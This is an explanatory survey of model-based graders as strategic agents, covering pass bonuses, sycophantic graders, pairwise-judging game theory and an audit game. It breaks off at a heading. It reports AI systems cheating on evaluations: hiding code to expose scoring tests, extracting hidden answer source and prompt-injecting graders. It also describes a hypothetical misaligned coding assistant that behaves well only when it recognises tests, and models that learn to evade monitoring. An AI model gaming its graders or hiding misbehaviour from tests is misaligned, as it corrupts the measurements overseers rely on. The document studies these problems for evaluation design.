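# Model-based graders as strategic agents in AI evaluation

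## What model-based graders are and why their incentives matter

A model-based grader is an AI model that scores or gives a verdict on the output of another AI system. It is usually a large language model that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for judging them, and returns a number or a choice, often with reasons. Authors also call graders judges, autograders, auditors, verifiers or experts. Here, "grader" covers all of these, as well as people and fixed programs that do the scoring. The responder is the system being graded.

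Developers turned to model-based graders because expert readers are slow and expensive, and a fixed program that can check whether an answer names the right city cannot judge open-ended work such as an essay. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a model-based grader on essays, biology questions and safety tests that experts had already graded. The simplest method, a prompt with a single rubric, did best. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert people at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the human comparison was a small pilot. The study also lists known faults of model-based graders, which tend to favour their own outputs, react to the order in which answers appear, and agree poorly with experts in specialised fields.

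The grader's task takes a few standard forms. In rubric scoring, the grader rates one answer on stated criteria, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a correct answer for comparison, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says helps on factual questions where the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable. These forms can be combined, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where the grader scores a single student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer. Pairwise and reference-guided prompts both go back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early source on model-based grading.

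In a test, people may use the score to rank systems or decide whether to release one. In training, the score serves as a reward. The responder produces many outputs, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The same grader can do both jobs. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes a model that compares an answer with a reference and returns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise, for use in tests or fine-tuning. OpenAI is withdrawing that product, but the design is widespread. In one training run in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini rated each response on a fixed scale, and a linear formula turned the rating into the reward. An older variant is the reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked and then scores new answers. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the development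 from reward models to prompted graders and to rubrics that serve as rewards.

Once a score has consequences, two separate problems arise. First, the responder may learn to produce outputs that score well instead of outputs that are good. OpenAI calls this grader hacking, and the symptom is a responder that scores well with the model-based grader and badly with human experts. A grader's manipulation resistance is how little a responder can raise its score without improving the output. Second, the grader's own reward may lead it to pass an output it has reason to think is bad.

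### A bonus for passing

Suppose half of a responder's outputs are good and half are bad. The grader cannot observe quality directly, but it forms a private judgment of each output that is right 80% of the time, for good and bad outputs alike. Someone who can later determine the output's true quality gives the grader a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. An output the grader judges good is then good with probability 0.8, so passing it brings an average reward of 0.8 and failing it brings 0.2. For an output it judges bad, the figures swap. The grader therefore does best by reporting its private judgment, and 80% of the outputs it passes are good.

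Now add a bonus *b* for every pass, right or wrong. The grader's average earnings become:

| Private reading | Earnings from a pass | Earnings from a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Output looks good | 0.8 + *b* | 0.2 |
| Output looks bad | 0.2 + *b* | 0.8 |

When the bonus *b* is below 0.6, it costs the payer money but changes no verdicts. The grader still reports its readings, so good and bad outputs get different verdicts often enough for a verdict to be informative. This is called separation. When *b* is above 0.6, the grader passes everything, which is called pooling. Its verdicts then carry no information, because the share of good outputs among those it passes falls to 50%, the share already known before grading.

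Either outcome can be stable. Suppose a developer gains 1 from releasing a good output and loses 2 from releasing a bad one. With no bonus, releasing a passed output is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the developer on average, and releasing a failed one is worth 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, so the developer releases only the passes. Neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, which makes their strategies an equilibrium. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write the condition as *U*ᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every player *i*. This means that no alternative strategy πᵢ gives player *i* more than πᵢ\* does while the others keep to their strategies π₋ᵢ\*.

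With *b* = 0.7 there is also an equilibrium, but it is useless. The grader passes everything, and an average output is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the developer releases nothing. The grader earns 1.2 per output, compared with the 1.15 it would earn by reporting its readings.

The pass rate alone is not enough to tell which situation holds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore separates a grader's accuracy on good outputs, *q*₁, from its accuracy on bad ones, *q*₀. If a share θ of the outputs is good, the grader passes θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) of them. A grader that passes everything has *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, so its pass rate is 1 for any θ. The gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs, *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, is a better measure of how well the grader separates them. In the example, this gap is 0.6 without a bonus and 0 once *b* exceeds 0.6.

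Real graders can come close to the pooling end. The ones in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones, so their pass rates for the two differed by less than 0.25. This result covers only one task, feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Graders can also pool without a pass bonus if most outputs are good. If 90% of outputs are good and the grader's reading is right 80% of the time, an output that reads as bad is still good with probability 0.69, so a grader rewarded only for accuracy will pass everything. OpenAI's guide advises developers to balance the dataset because a model learns to guess the label that dominates it.

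A responder that adapts to the grader makes the grader's readings less reliable. Suppose the responder learns to polish its bad outputs until half of them, instead of a fifth, read as good. Even with no bonus, the share of good outputs among the passes drops from 80% to 62%. A bad reading also becomes weaker evidence, since only 71% of the outputs that read as bad are bad, and a bonus of 0.43 is now enough to make the grader pass everything. The two problems therefore compound, but they need different remedies, because a better payment rule cannot recover information that the reading no longer contains.

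### What an incentive is for a trained model

The grader in the example calculates its earnings, but a language model may not, which raises the question of what it means for a model to have incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an operational definition, under which a model has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally increases the probability of that behaviour. The definition does not require the model to reason consciously about rewards. The paper applies it both to a model that solves tasks and to a grader that is rewarded for catching errors.

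Suppose a grader is being trained with the bonus at 0.7. It mostly fails outputs that read as bad, but occasionally samples a pass. The fails receive an average reward of 0.8 and the passes 0.9, so the updates shift probability toward passing. After enough updates, the grader passes nearly everything, even though it never represented the bonus or weighed it against anything.

Training of this sort improves a grader's reward only locally, because it reinforces only behaviour that the model already tries. A grader that never passes outputs it judges bad may therefore never learn to pass them, even if doing so would earn more reward. Conversely, rewards for passing good-looking outputs might create a general habit of passing, even at a bonus well below the 0.6 that would change a calculating player's behaviour. A strategic player chooses its behaviour for the reward it brings, given what the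 others do, while a trained model behaves in ways that its reward signal has made more likely. These can differ, so a learned grader, meaning a model-based grader whose behaviour comes from training, may not play the strategy that a theorem assigns to it.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, take a similar view of responders. Their argument requires only that a system behave as if it reasoned strategically. They point to weeds that deceived farmers without any planning, having evolved to resemble a crop because people pulled up the plants that looked different. Their AI example is a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn grasping from human feedback but instead learned to look to its human judges as though it had grasped the object.

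This makes an equilibrium a less reliable guide to what a trained system will do. According to Cai and colleagues, its practical significance depends on whether training converges to it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that most economic models hold a player's goals fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can change an AI system's goals in response to what the system has just done. The agenda also lists as an open question how systems with limited computing power depart from optimal play. Many graders in use are general-purpose models that a developer has simply prompted, so they receive no reward for their verdicts. Any bias such a grader has toward passing work comes from its earlier training, and the developer can't correct it by removing a bonus.

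### Evaluators with interests of their own

The pass bonus is less artificial than it looks, because human institutions give evaluators similar incentives. Most research on gaming treats evaluation as a contest between a person who wants a good result and an evaluator who wants the truth. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives the evaluator interests of its own and adds a third player, society, on whose behalf the evaluator is supposed to act.

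Their model describes the person under evaluation by a state, which includes both ability and how the person acquired it. Four sets of states define a case. *I*ₛ holds the states that society wants to identify, *I*ₑ the states that the evaluator wants to identify for its own purposes, *P* the states that pass the test, and *R* the states that the person can reach with the effort available. In a good evaluation, a state in *R* belongs to *P* if and only if it belongs to *I*ₛ. An evaluation can fail because the performance misrepresents ability, the test poorly measures what the evaluator wants to identify, or the evaluator wants to identify something other than what society does. An evaluator with a pass bonus has the third problem, which a more accurate test would not fix.

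Grade inflation is the clearest case Laufer and colleagues give. They cite a survey of 200 American institutions in which the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and universities benefit from them when graduates do well on the job market and alumni donate. Teachers who grade generously also get better reviews from their students. In a model with only the student and the university, grade inflation looks harmless because both are better off. The harm shows up once the model includes the people who rely on grades to tell students apart.

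The same framework also shows that adapting to a grader is not always bad. Laufer and colleagues imagine a capable law graduate who takes up golf because a snobbish firm hires golfers. She games the firm's test, yet the outcome is the one society wants. A responder that learns to satisfy a sound rubric has likewise improved, and harm comes only where *P* and *I*ₛ differ. The framework sorts cases but has no payoffs or equilibrium, so it cannot predict how strong an interest has to be before the verdicts change. The worked example does predict this, with a threshold of 0.6.

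For a model-based grader, *I*ₑ would come from the reward signal in its training, and perhaps also from the interests of the company that runs it. Laufer and colleagues observe that each evaluator may need its own overseer, which may in turn need another. The worked example avoided this regress by assuming that someone could settle the truth afterwards. Such a trusted grader is a person, program or answer key whose verdicts count as correct and which needs no incentive. Where it cannot check everything, designers can build a grader hierarchy, in which graders at each level grade those at the level below. Where no trusted grader exists, designers can use peer prediction, which rewards each grader based on how its report relates to other graders' reports, without known answers.

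### Responders that react to the test

Kovařík and colleagues focus on the other side, the responder. They argue that a test is weak evidence about later behaviour unless its design allows for systems that understand their situation and act strategically, and that game theory can expose the assumptions behind a claim that a system is safe. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant and releases it only if no test finds a security vulnerability. If released, the assistant will be used 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write vulnerable code once in use.

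If a misaligned assistant plants a vulnerability in a fixed 1% of tasks, it passes all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 times, so a clean record is close to proof of good intent. If it can recognise tests, it behaves well in all of them, and a clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. This is pooling again, this time produced by the responder. In an intermediate case, the assistant is strategic but cannot tell tests from real use. If it gains nothing from being kept out of use or from writing secure code, its best plan is to plant a vulnerability in about one task in 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and about ten vulnerabilities in use if it does. A clean record then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to roughly 27%, which is useful evidence but much weaker than in the first case.

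All of this assumes that the company recognises a vulnerability when it finds one. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant with a third option, which is to pretend to comply while serving its own aims with no risk of detection. A misaligned assistant would then never truly comply, and more tests would not help. They warn against treating such toy models as descriptions of reality. They also discuss the objection that research should wait for firmer evidence of scheming, and reply that scheming might escape detection and that remedies take time to develop. The objection was stronger in 2025, when the clearest incidents were few and harmless.

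A year later, reactions to grading were frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some submissions the model hid code designed to reveal the tests that would score it, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the suite at over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. The estimate depended on how METR scored the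 cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, and changing the scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol.

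In METR's examples, responders targeted hidden tests and stored answers, so the examples show reactions to grading in general, not to model-based graders in particular. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) hints at the narrower effect. It added rules to its grader's prompt after preliminary experiments produced adversarial outputs, including prompt injection, which is text in an answer that tries to give the grader instructions. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed to aim mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

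METR's position in June is a small example of the evaluator problem. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR took some comfort from the fact that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of its own. A future model that cheated much less could worry METR more, since training might have taught it to evade monitoring. A well-behaved model and one skilled at hiding its misbehaviour would both produce a clean record. METR holds that no traditional pre-release test can rule out such concealment, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

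## A grader choosing between an informed and an uninformed answer

Comparing two answers to the same question can help a grader tell an honest system from a skilful bluffer when a clean record might not, because the bluffer's answer may conflict with an informed one. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) works out how much this helps when exactly one of two responders knows the truth and both want only to be chosen.

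The paper's leading example is a person who compares answers from two chatbots. One chatbot has the document, data or tool that the question calls for. The other lacks it but can still write a plausible answer. Neither tries to deceive her, and each earns a reward only when she picks its answer. The paper calls the grader the judge, the informed responder the expert and the uninformed responder the quack.

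### The game

The correct answer is a number ω between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The informed responder sees ω exactly, while the uninformed one learns nothing about it. Both responders know which of them is informed, but the grader initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. The responders answer at the same time, each naming a number *m* between −1 and 1.

The grader receives a private signal *s* = ω + ε. The error ε is equally likely to take any value between −*e* and *e*, so a larger *e* (up to 1) means a less knowledgeable grader. After seeing both answers and her signal, she must pick one responder. She earns 1 if she picks the informed one and 0 otherwise, and each responder earns 1 if picked and 0 otherwise. She cannot make side payments.

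An answer fits her signal if |*m* − *s*| ≤ *e*. An answer that does not fit cannot be true, but one that fits may still be false. Her knowledge works like a set of elementary facts that rule out some claims. Hörner and Onuchic give the example of someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero and can therefore expose a fake historian who mentions one.

Answers near the middle of the range look plausible to the grader more often than answers near the ends. With *e* = 0.25, a blind guess fits 25% of the time if it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 12.5% of the time if it is 1 or −1. In the model, "extreme" means only that an answer is less likely, in advance, to look plausible to the grader. Pandering means shifting answers toward the middle. The paper treats this as a form of sycophancy because the chatbot gives the person what she is already inclined to accept.

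### Why the grader favours the more extreme answer

The game has many equilibria. In one, called pooling, both responders ignore the truth and the grader picks at random. Theorem 1 describes the equilibrium that is best for the grader, in which the informed responder reports ω truthfully and the uninformed responder draws its answer uniformly at random from the whole range. Over many questions, the two produce the same spread of answers, but the informed responder's answers match the questions.

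If only one answer fits the grader's signal, the grader picks it and is certain to be right, because the true answer always fits. If both fit, the evidence favors neither, because the joint probability density of the two answers and the signal is ½ × ½ × 1/(2*e*) whichever responder is informed. The grader therefore loses no accuracy by choosing either answer and can break the tie on other grounds. In the equilibrium, it leans toward the more extreme answer.

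Both answers fit with probability *e* − *e*²/3, and in those cases the grader is wrong half the time. She is right with probability 1 − (*e* − *e*²/3)/2, which is 0.885 at *e* = 0.25, 0.792 at *e* = 0.5, and two thirds at *e* = 1, the noisiest signal the model allows.

To see why the grader leans, suppose instead that the grader tossed a coin whenever both answers fitted. The uninformed responder would then stay in the middle of the range to maximise its chance of fitting. The table shows its prospects at *e* = 0.25 when the informed responder tells the truth.

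| Uninformed responder's answer | Chance that it fits | Chance of winning with coin flips | Chance of winning once it fits, equilibrium rule | Overall chance of winning, equilibrium rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| 0.75 or −0.75 | 21.9% | 10.9% | 52.4% | 11.5% |
| 1 or −1 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 91.7% | 11.5% |

With coin flips, the safest answers win twice as often as the most extreme ones. The equilibrium rule favors extreme answers when they fit, by exactly enough to offset how rarely they fit. Every answer then has the same chance of winning, so the uninformed responder gains nothing by pandering.

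Hörner and Onuchic construct one such rule. When both answers fit, the more extreme one wins with a probability that depends only on its distance from zero, rising from ½ at the centre to 1 − *e*/3 at the ends. The probability rises even across the middle range, where all answers fit equally often, because an answer there loses many ties to more extreme ones and must win enough ties against less extreme ones to compensate. Always choosing the more extreme of two fitting answers would not work, because an answer of 0 would never win and the uninformed responder would avoid the centre.

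The informed responder faces an opponent whose answers are spread evenly over the range. Under the rule, no answer is better than any other for the uninformed responder. The informed responder knows ω, and a true answer always fits, so giving a false one can only lower its chance of being picked. This would hold even if the grader picked the false answer every time neither answer fitted.

Coin flips reduce the grader's accuracy less than one might expect. By the same arithmetic, an uninformed responder that panders to a coin-flipping grader wins 12.5% of the time at *e* = 0.25 instead of 11.5%, and 25% instead of 20.8% at *e* = 0.5. The kind of error changes more, since all the false answers she accepts are now safe ones. A rational grader would exploit this pandering, which is why the uninformed responder returns to the full range. If it kept to answers between −0.5 and 0.5 and she knew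 it, she could be sure that any fitting answer outside that range came from the informed responder, and at *e* = 0.25 she would err only 10.4% of the time.

Earlier work was more pessimistic. In a 2006 model by the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen, a speaker who wants to seem expert slants reports toward what the listener already believes, and truth-telling is generally not an equilibrium. Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference to the speaker's payoff. In the earlier model, the speaker's reward is the listener's belief about its expertise, so two equally credible answers must be rewarded equally. A listener who has to choose between answers can treat equally credible ones differently, and Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium depends on this.

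### Uneven questions, reputations and partial knowledge

The informed responder still tells the truth in every extension in the paper, but the uninformed one begins to pander in most of them. For example, if correct answers cluster tightly enough around the middle instead of spreading evenly, the uninformed responder stops giving answers beyond some cut-off and copies the distribution of true answers inside it. The grader can then tell that any answer beyond the cut-off came from the informed responder.

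Reputation has a similar effect. Suppose the grader initially believes that the first responder is the informed one with probability 0.6, and *e* is still 0.25. If that favoured responder is in fact uninformed, it keeps its answers within two thirds of the range on either side of zero, while an uninformed responder that is disfavoured still uses the whole range. At a prior probability of 0.75, the grader picks the favoured responder whenever its answer fits. The grader then errs only 6.25% of the time, but every error favours the responder with the better reputation. Hörner and Onuchic predict from this that a well-regarded chatbot without access to the facts should hallucinate more conservatively than a poorly regarded one. An experimenter could test this by changing which system's name the evaluator sees.

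The most general version drops the assumption that one responder knows everything and the other nothing. Instead, the informed responder has a noisy signal of the truth, and the uninformed one has a degraded copy of that signal, as if one chatbot had read a document and the other a garbled summary of it. Under a technical regularity condition, the better-informed responder still does best by reporting its signal honestly. The proof does not apply if each responder has its own independent noisy information. Two models from different developers, with different training data and different gaps in knowledge, may well be closer to that case.

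The result also depends on the grader comparing responders. When the grader instead chooses between a single responder and a fixed alternative, an uninformed responder sometimes overuses extreme answers, because an extreme claim that passes the check is stronger evidence of knowledge. A developer who switches from pairwise comparison to scoring answers one at a time could therefore change the direction in which uninformed responders bluff.

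### Why commitment and longer debate do not help

Hörner and Onuchic prove that in their setting, announcing a reward rule in advance or letting the two responders argue for several rounds would not help the grader catch the uninformed responder more often than in the equilibrium just described.

Under any procedure, the uninformed responder can pretend to be informed and answer as it likes. To stop it from bluffing, the procedure must give it at least as good a chance of winning as bluffing would. Its chance of winning is the grader's error rate, so no procedure can push that rate below (*e* − *e*²/3)/2, which is what the best bluff achieves against the grader's best reply. The equilibrium already attains that bound. The extra rounds can even hurt the grader. If the responders speak in turn and the second hears the first, every truth-telling equilibrium is worse for a grader with *e* below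 0.25.

The proof depends on the rule that the grader must choose one of the responders. A grader who could reject both, and could commit to doing so, would identify the informed one perfectly, because both responders know which of them is informed. In training, a developer can often withhold the reward from both answers, so this assumption is harder to justify in AI than in a courtroom or an election. The proof also assumes that the responders exchange claims about ω without evidence that anyone could check, so the theorem doesn't cover debates whose arguments include checkable steps.

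### A learned grader in her place

The discussion so far concerns a human evaluator who draws correct conclusions from what she sees. The theorem does not cover the case where a learned grader replaces her.

The tie-breaking rule is the difficult part. In equilibrium, when both answers fit, either choice is right half the time. A grader trained for accuracy therefore gets the same reward whichever answer it favours, and its reward does not directly train it to put a premium on the more extreme one. Training pushes it that way only when the uninformed responder drifts from equilibrium. If that responder starts to pander, the more extreme of two fitting answers is more often the informed one, so training would reward the grader for preferring it. A grader that keeps training alongside its responders might stay close to the right rule, but one that a developer has prompted and left unchanged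 keeps whatever tie-breaking habit it started with.

Many learned graders score each answer instead of choosing between two. If the score reflects how credible the answer is, two equally credible answers earn the same reward, as in the coin-flip case. Hörner and Onuchic make this point about rewards that mechanically follow an evaluator's beliefs, and conclude that such rewards encourage sycophancy.

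The problem is worse if training has fixed the opposite preference in the grader, so that it always picks the safer of two answers that fit its signal. The uninformed responder then does best by answering 0 every time. Suppose *e* = 0.25 and the true answer is 0.1. The answer 0 fits the grader's signal with probability 0.8, and the grader then picks it over the true answer, so an informed responder that answers truthfully wins only 20% of the time. If it also answers 0, the two answers are identical and it wins half the time. The informed responder therefore does better by copying the safe answer whenever the truth lies within *e* of zero. The next table gives the model's results when both responders adapt fully to a grader that never changes.

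| What the grader does when both answers fit | Chosen answer is true, *e* = 0.25 | Chosen answer is true, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule, favouring the extreme | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| Coin flip | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Always the safer answer | 68.8% | 37.5% |

Under the last rule, the grader still picks the informed responder 81% of the time at *e* = 0.25 and 62.5% of the time at *e* = 0.5, but that responder often no longer says what it knows. Breaking ties at random gives uninformed responders a reason to pander to the grader. Breaking ties toward the familiar answer does too, and it also gives informed responders a reason to withhold the right answer.

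### Do learned graders favour agreeable or familiar answers?

Which answer a grader prefers depends on the kind of grader. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared graders with people on answers altered to carry a particular bias. Language models prompted to act as graders preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The study's four reward models stayed close to the human rate on sycophancy but departed from human preferences on other biases.

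Other reward models do worse when a user states an opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a user's suggested answer to each question and counted how often a reward model that had been right switched to the suggested answer. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%. Size seems to help within one family, where an 8-billion-parameter model switched less often than a 0.6-billion-parameter one on all four sets. Editing the model's internal representation of agreement to remove the tendency had mixed results. One model's rate on one set fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while another's rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

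In the model's terms, a grader that abandons a correct answer because the user prefers another passes over the better-supported response, which no tie-breaking rule can fix. In the game, a responder panders to the grader's expectations, which it knows only on average, whereas in these tests the agreeable answer matches an opinion in the prompt, which any responder can read. Pandering should therefore be easier in practice than in the theory.

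Evidence on familiarity is weaker. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that ten reward models tended to give higher scores to more common words when scoring single words. For a prompt about the "best" thing, this pattern held in all ten models, but in only two after adjusting for how positive each word is. For a prompt about the "worst" thing, it held in seven models before the adjustment and eight after. The paper suggests that the pattern may come from the underlying language model, which learned from ordinary text before being trained to score answers.

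The central finding of *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) is that post-training, the stage that shapes a model into an assistant, makes the model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it grades. If the preference predates post-training, changing post-training may not remove it. The paper cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that graders' apparent preference for their own text is really a preference for text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The 2026 paper also notes that improbable text is often defective, so a grader that marks it down will frequently be right.

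None of these studies isolates the choice that matters in the game, which is between two answers that are equally credible given what the grader knows. A preference for agreeable answers measured across all pairs might be weaker in that subset, or it might be stronger because the grader has fewer other reasons to prefer one answer. A direct test would use pairs in which the grader cannot rule out either answer and only one is unusual, and would record how often the grader chooses the unusual one.

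The evidence is stronger that such a preference, once present, spreads to responders. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training with a reward model increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the responder already produces. It also identifies a form of bias in human comparisons that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. In its experiments, the bias in the reward predicted the direction in which behaviour shifted.

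Responders sometimes hold back their own judgment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models to judge cases independently and then to reply to the user concerned. The replies were more agreeable or non-committal than the independent judgments, and the difference was statistically significant for every model. In cases about whether the user had done wrong, models switched from blaming the user to absolving them more often than the reverse. This resembles the informed responder that answers 0 even though it knows a better answer. The study measured finished models, so it does not show whether the graders that trained them caused the behaviour.

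### Competition among models that want different things

In Hörner and Onuchic's game, each responder wants to be chosen. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study responders that care about what the user does afterwards and disagree about what that should be. They ask whether a user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned model from several misaligned models.

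The answer depends on a condition called approximate market alignment. When the user takes action *a* and the facts turn out to be *y*, her utility is *u*(*a*, *y*) and the *i*-th provider's is *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*), all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant *c*, such that |Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action and every state of the facts. Some weighted average of the providers' utilities must therefore be close to the user's, up to a constant, but no single provider's has to be.

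Their example is a doctor who consults medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favors good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, one company's gain from a biased prescription is another's loss, so the biases cancel in the average and only the interest in good treatment remains. The condition fails when the providers all share an interest that the user lacks, such as profiting from longer conversations, because no average of their aims removes it.

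Collina and colleagues prove their guarantee for several arrangements, and the one closest to grading is a selection game. Providers commit to their models, and the user evaluates them all and then works only with the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium, her expected utility is at most 2ε below what a single perfectly aligned model would give her.

Suppose she were getting less than that. Any provider could then win her business by offering the perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium no provider gains from this, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities is no higher under the aligned model than it already is. That average is within ε of her utility in both situations, so the aligned model can raise her utility by at most 2ε, which contradicts the supposition. If she talks to all the models at once, the same bound holds provided an aligned model could teach her the best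 action. A version with extra error terms covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to pick better actions, but doesn't always pick the best.

The result depends on competition. Collina and colleagues give a counterexample in which a judge in a criminal trial hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and her utility is exactly the sum of theirs. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and she gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer plans as though the judge hears nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer reveals only part of the truth. Her expected utility is then 5/3 instead of 2, even though she combines both accounts.

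One way to justify the condition is to assume that every developer aims at the user's utility but makes random errors. Under the resulting formula, with ten actions, ten possible states and a 95% chance of success, 415 independently drawn models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1, and the user could still lose 0.2 on a scale of 1. Real markets may need fewer models. But if models share training data or imitate one another, their errors are not independent, so adding more of them may help less than the formula implies.

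Their experiments are more encouraging. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing the providers. The best weighted combination of providers had about 52% lower mean squared error than the best single provider. On film ratings, with real viewers' averages as the target, the error was 71 to 75% lower, depending on whether the weights had to sum to 1. Simple averaging did badly, and on the films it did worse than the best single provider, so the weights matter. Combinations also beat the best single model at matching individual people's answers to opinion polls. These tests measure average error, while the stated condition limits the worst case. For the selection game, the proof requires the condition to hold only for outcomes that can arise in equilibrium or under the aligned model.

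Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game with up to six providers and small tables of utilities. They found equilibria by letting providers take turns making profitable changes, and separately by searching for the equilibrium worst for the user. The user's utility was usually above the predicted bound, sometimes equal to it, and never below it. In most cases, going from one provider to two was enough to raise it significantly. However, the simulation computed each provider's best move from the tables, and no language model played the game. The researchers also acknowledge that real equilibria of this kind may be too hard to compute.

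Unlike Hörner and Onuchic's grader, the user in the selection game knows each model's average value to her before she chooses. A developer who left that evaluation to a learned grader would lose the guarantee as stated, because providers would compete to satisfy the grader's preferences. If the grader preferred sycophantic answers as often as the prompted graders in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, a provider could win the contract by supplying such answers.

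## A grader paid to catch errors

The graders in the games above get their information without effort. Checking an output usually takes effort, so a grader has reason to check only when errors are common enough to make it worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues model this problem as a game in which a responder (the "solver") produces a good or bad output and a grader (the "auditor") chooses whether to check it. In the game's equilibrium, punishing bad outputs more harshly reduces checking and leaves the number of bad outputs unchanged.

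### Rewards and equilibrium

For a given prompt, the responder produces a good output with probability *p*, and the grader audits with probability *q*. The grader decides without seeing the output, so an audit is a spot check. It sends the output to a more expensive procedure that establishes whether the output is good. In the basic model, this procedure is a trusted grader that never errs. The payoffs are:

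- r_A, the responder's reward when an audit finds its output good, and also when nobody audits
- r_M, the responder's lower and usually negative reward when an audit finds its output bad
- Ω, an extra gain from a bad output, audited or not
- r_catch, the grader's reward for auditing a bad output
- r_fp, the grader's loss for auditing a good one
- r_audit, the cost of any audit

The gain Ω represents the lasting effects of earlier training. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to give a plausible wrong answer when it should say "I don't know."

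A good output brings the responder r_A in every case. A bad one brings r_A if the grader does not audit and r_M if it does, plus Ω either way. The advantage of a good output is therefore

q(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

A grader that does not audit earns nothing. One that audits earns (1 − p)r_catch − p·r_fp − r_audit on average, which is the same as

r_catch − r_audit − p(r_catch + r_fp).

The paper calls these two expressions the deterrence margin and the audit margin. When the deterrence margin is positive, the player producing outputs does better by producing good ones, and when the audit margin is positive, the grader does better by auditing. When either margin is negative, that player does better by doing the opposite.

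No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the responder always produces good outputs, audits only cost the grader money, so it stops. Without audits, a bad output earns Ω at no risk, so the responder switches to bad outputs. Audits then pay again, and once the grader resumes them the responder goes back to good outputs. This holds whenever Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, a catch pays more than an audit costs, and auditing a good output loses money. The only equilibrium is then a mixed one, in which both margins are zero and each player is indifferent between its options:

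p = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) and q = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

With r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.5 and r_audit = 0.2, the responder produces good outputs with probability 0.8/1.5, or about 53%, and the grader audits with probability 0.5/2, or 25%.

### The paradox of penalties

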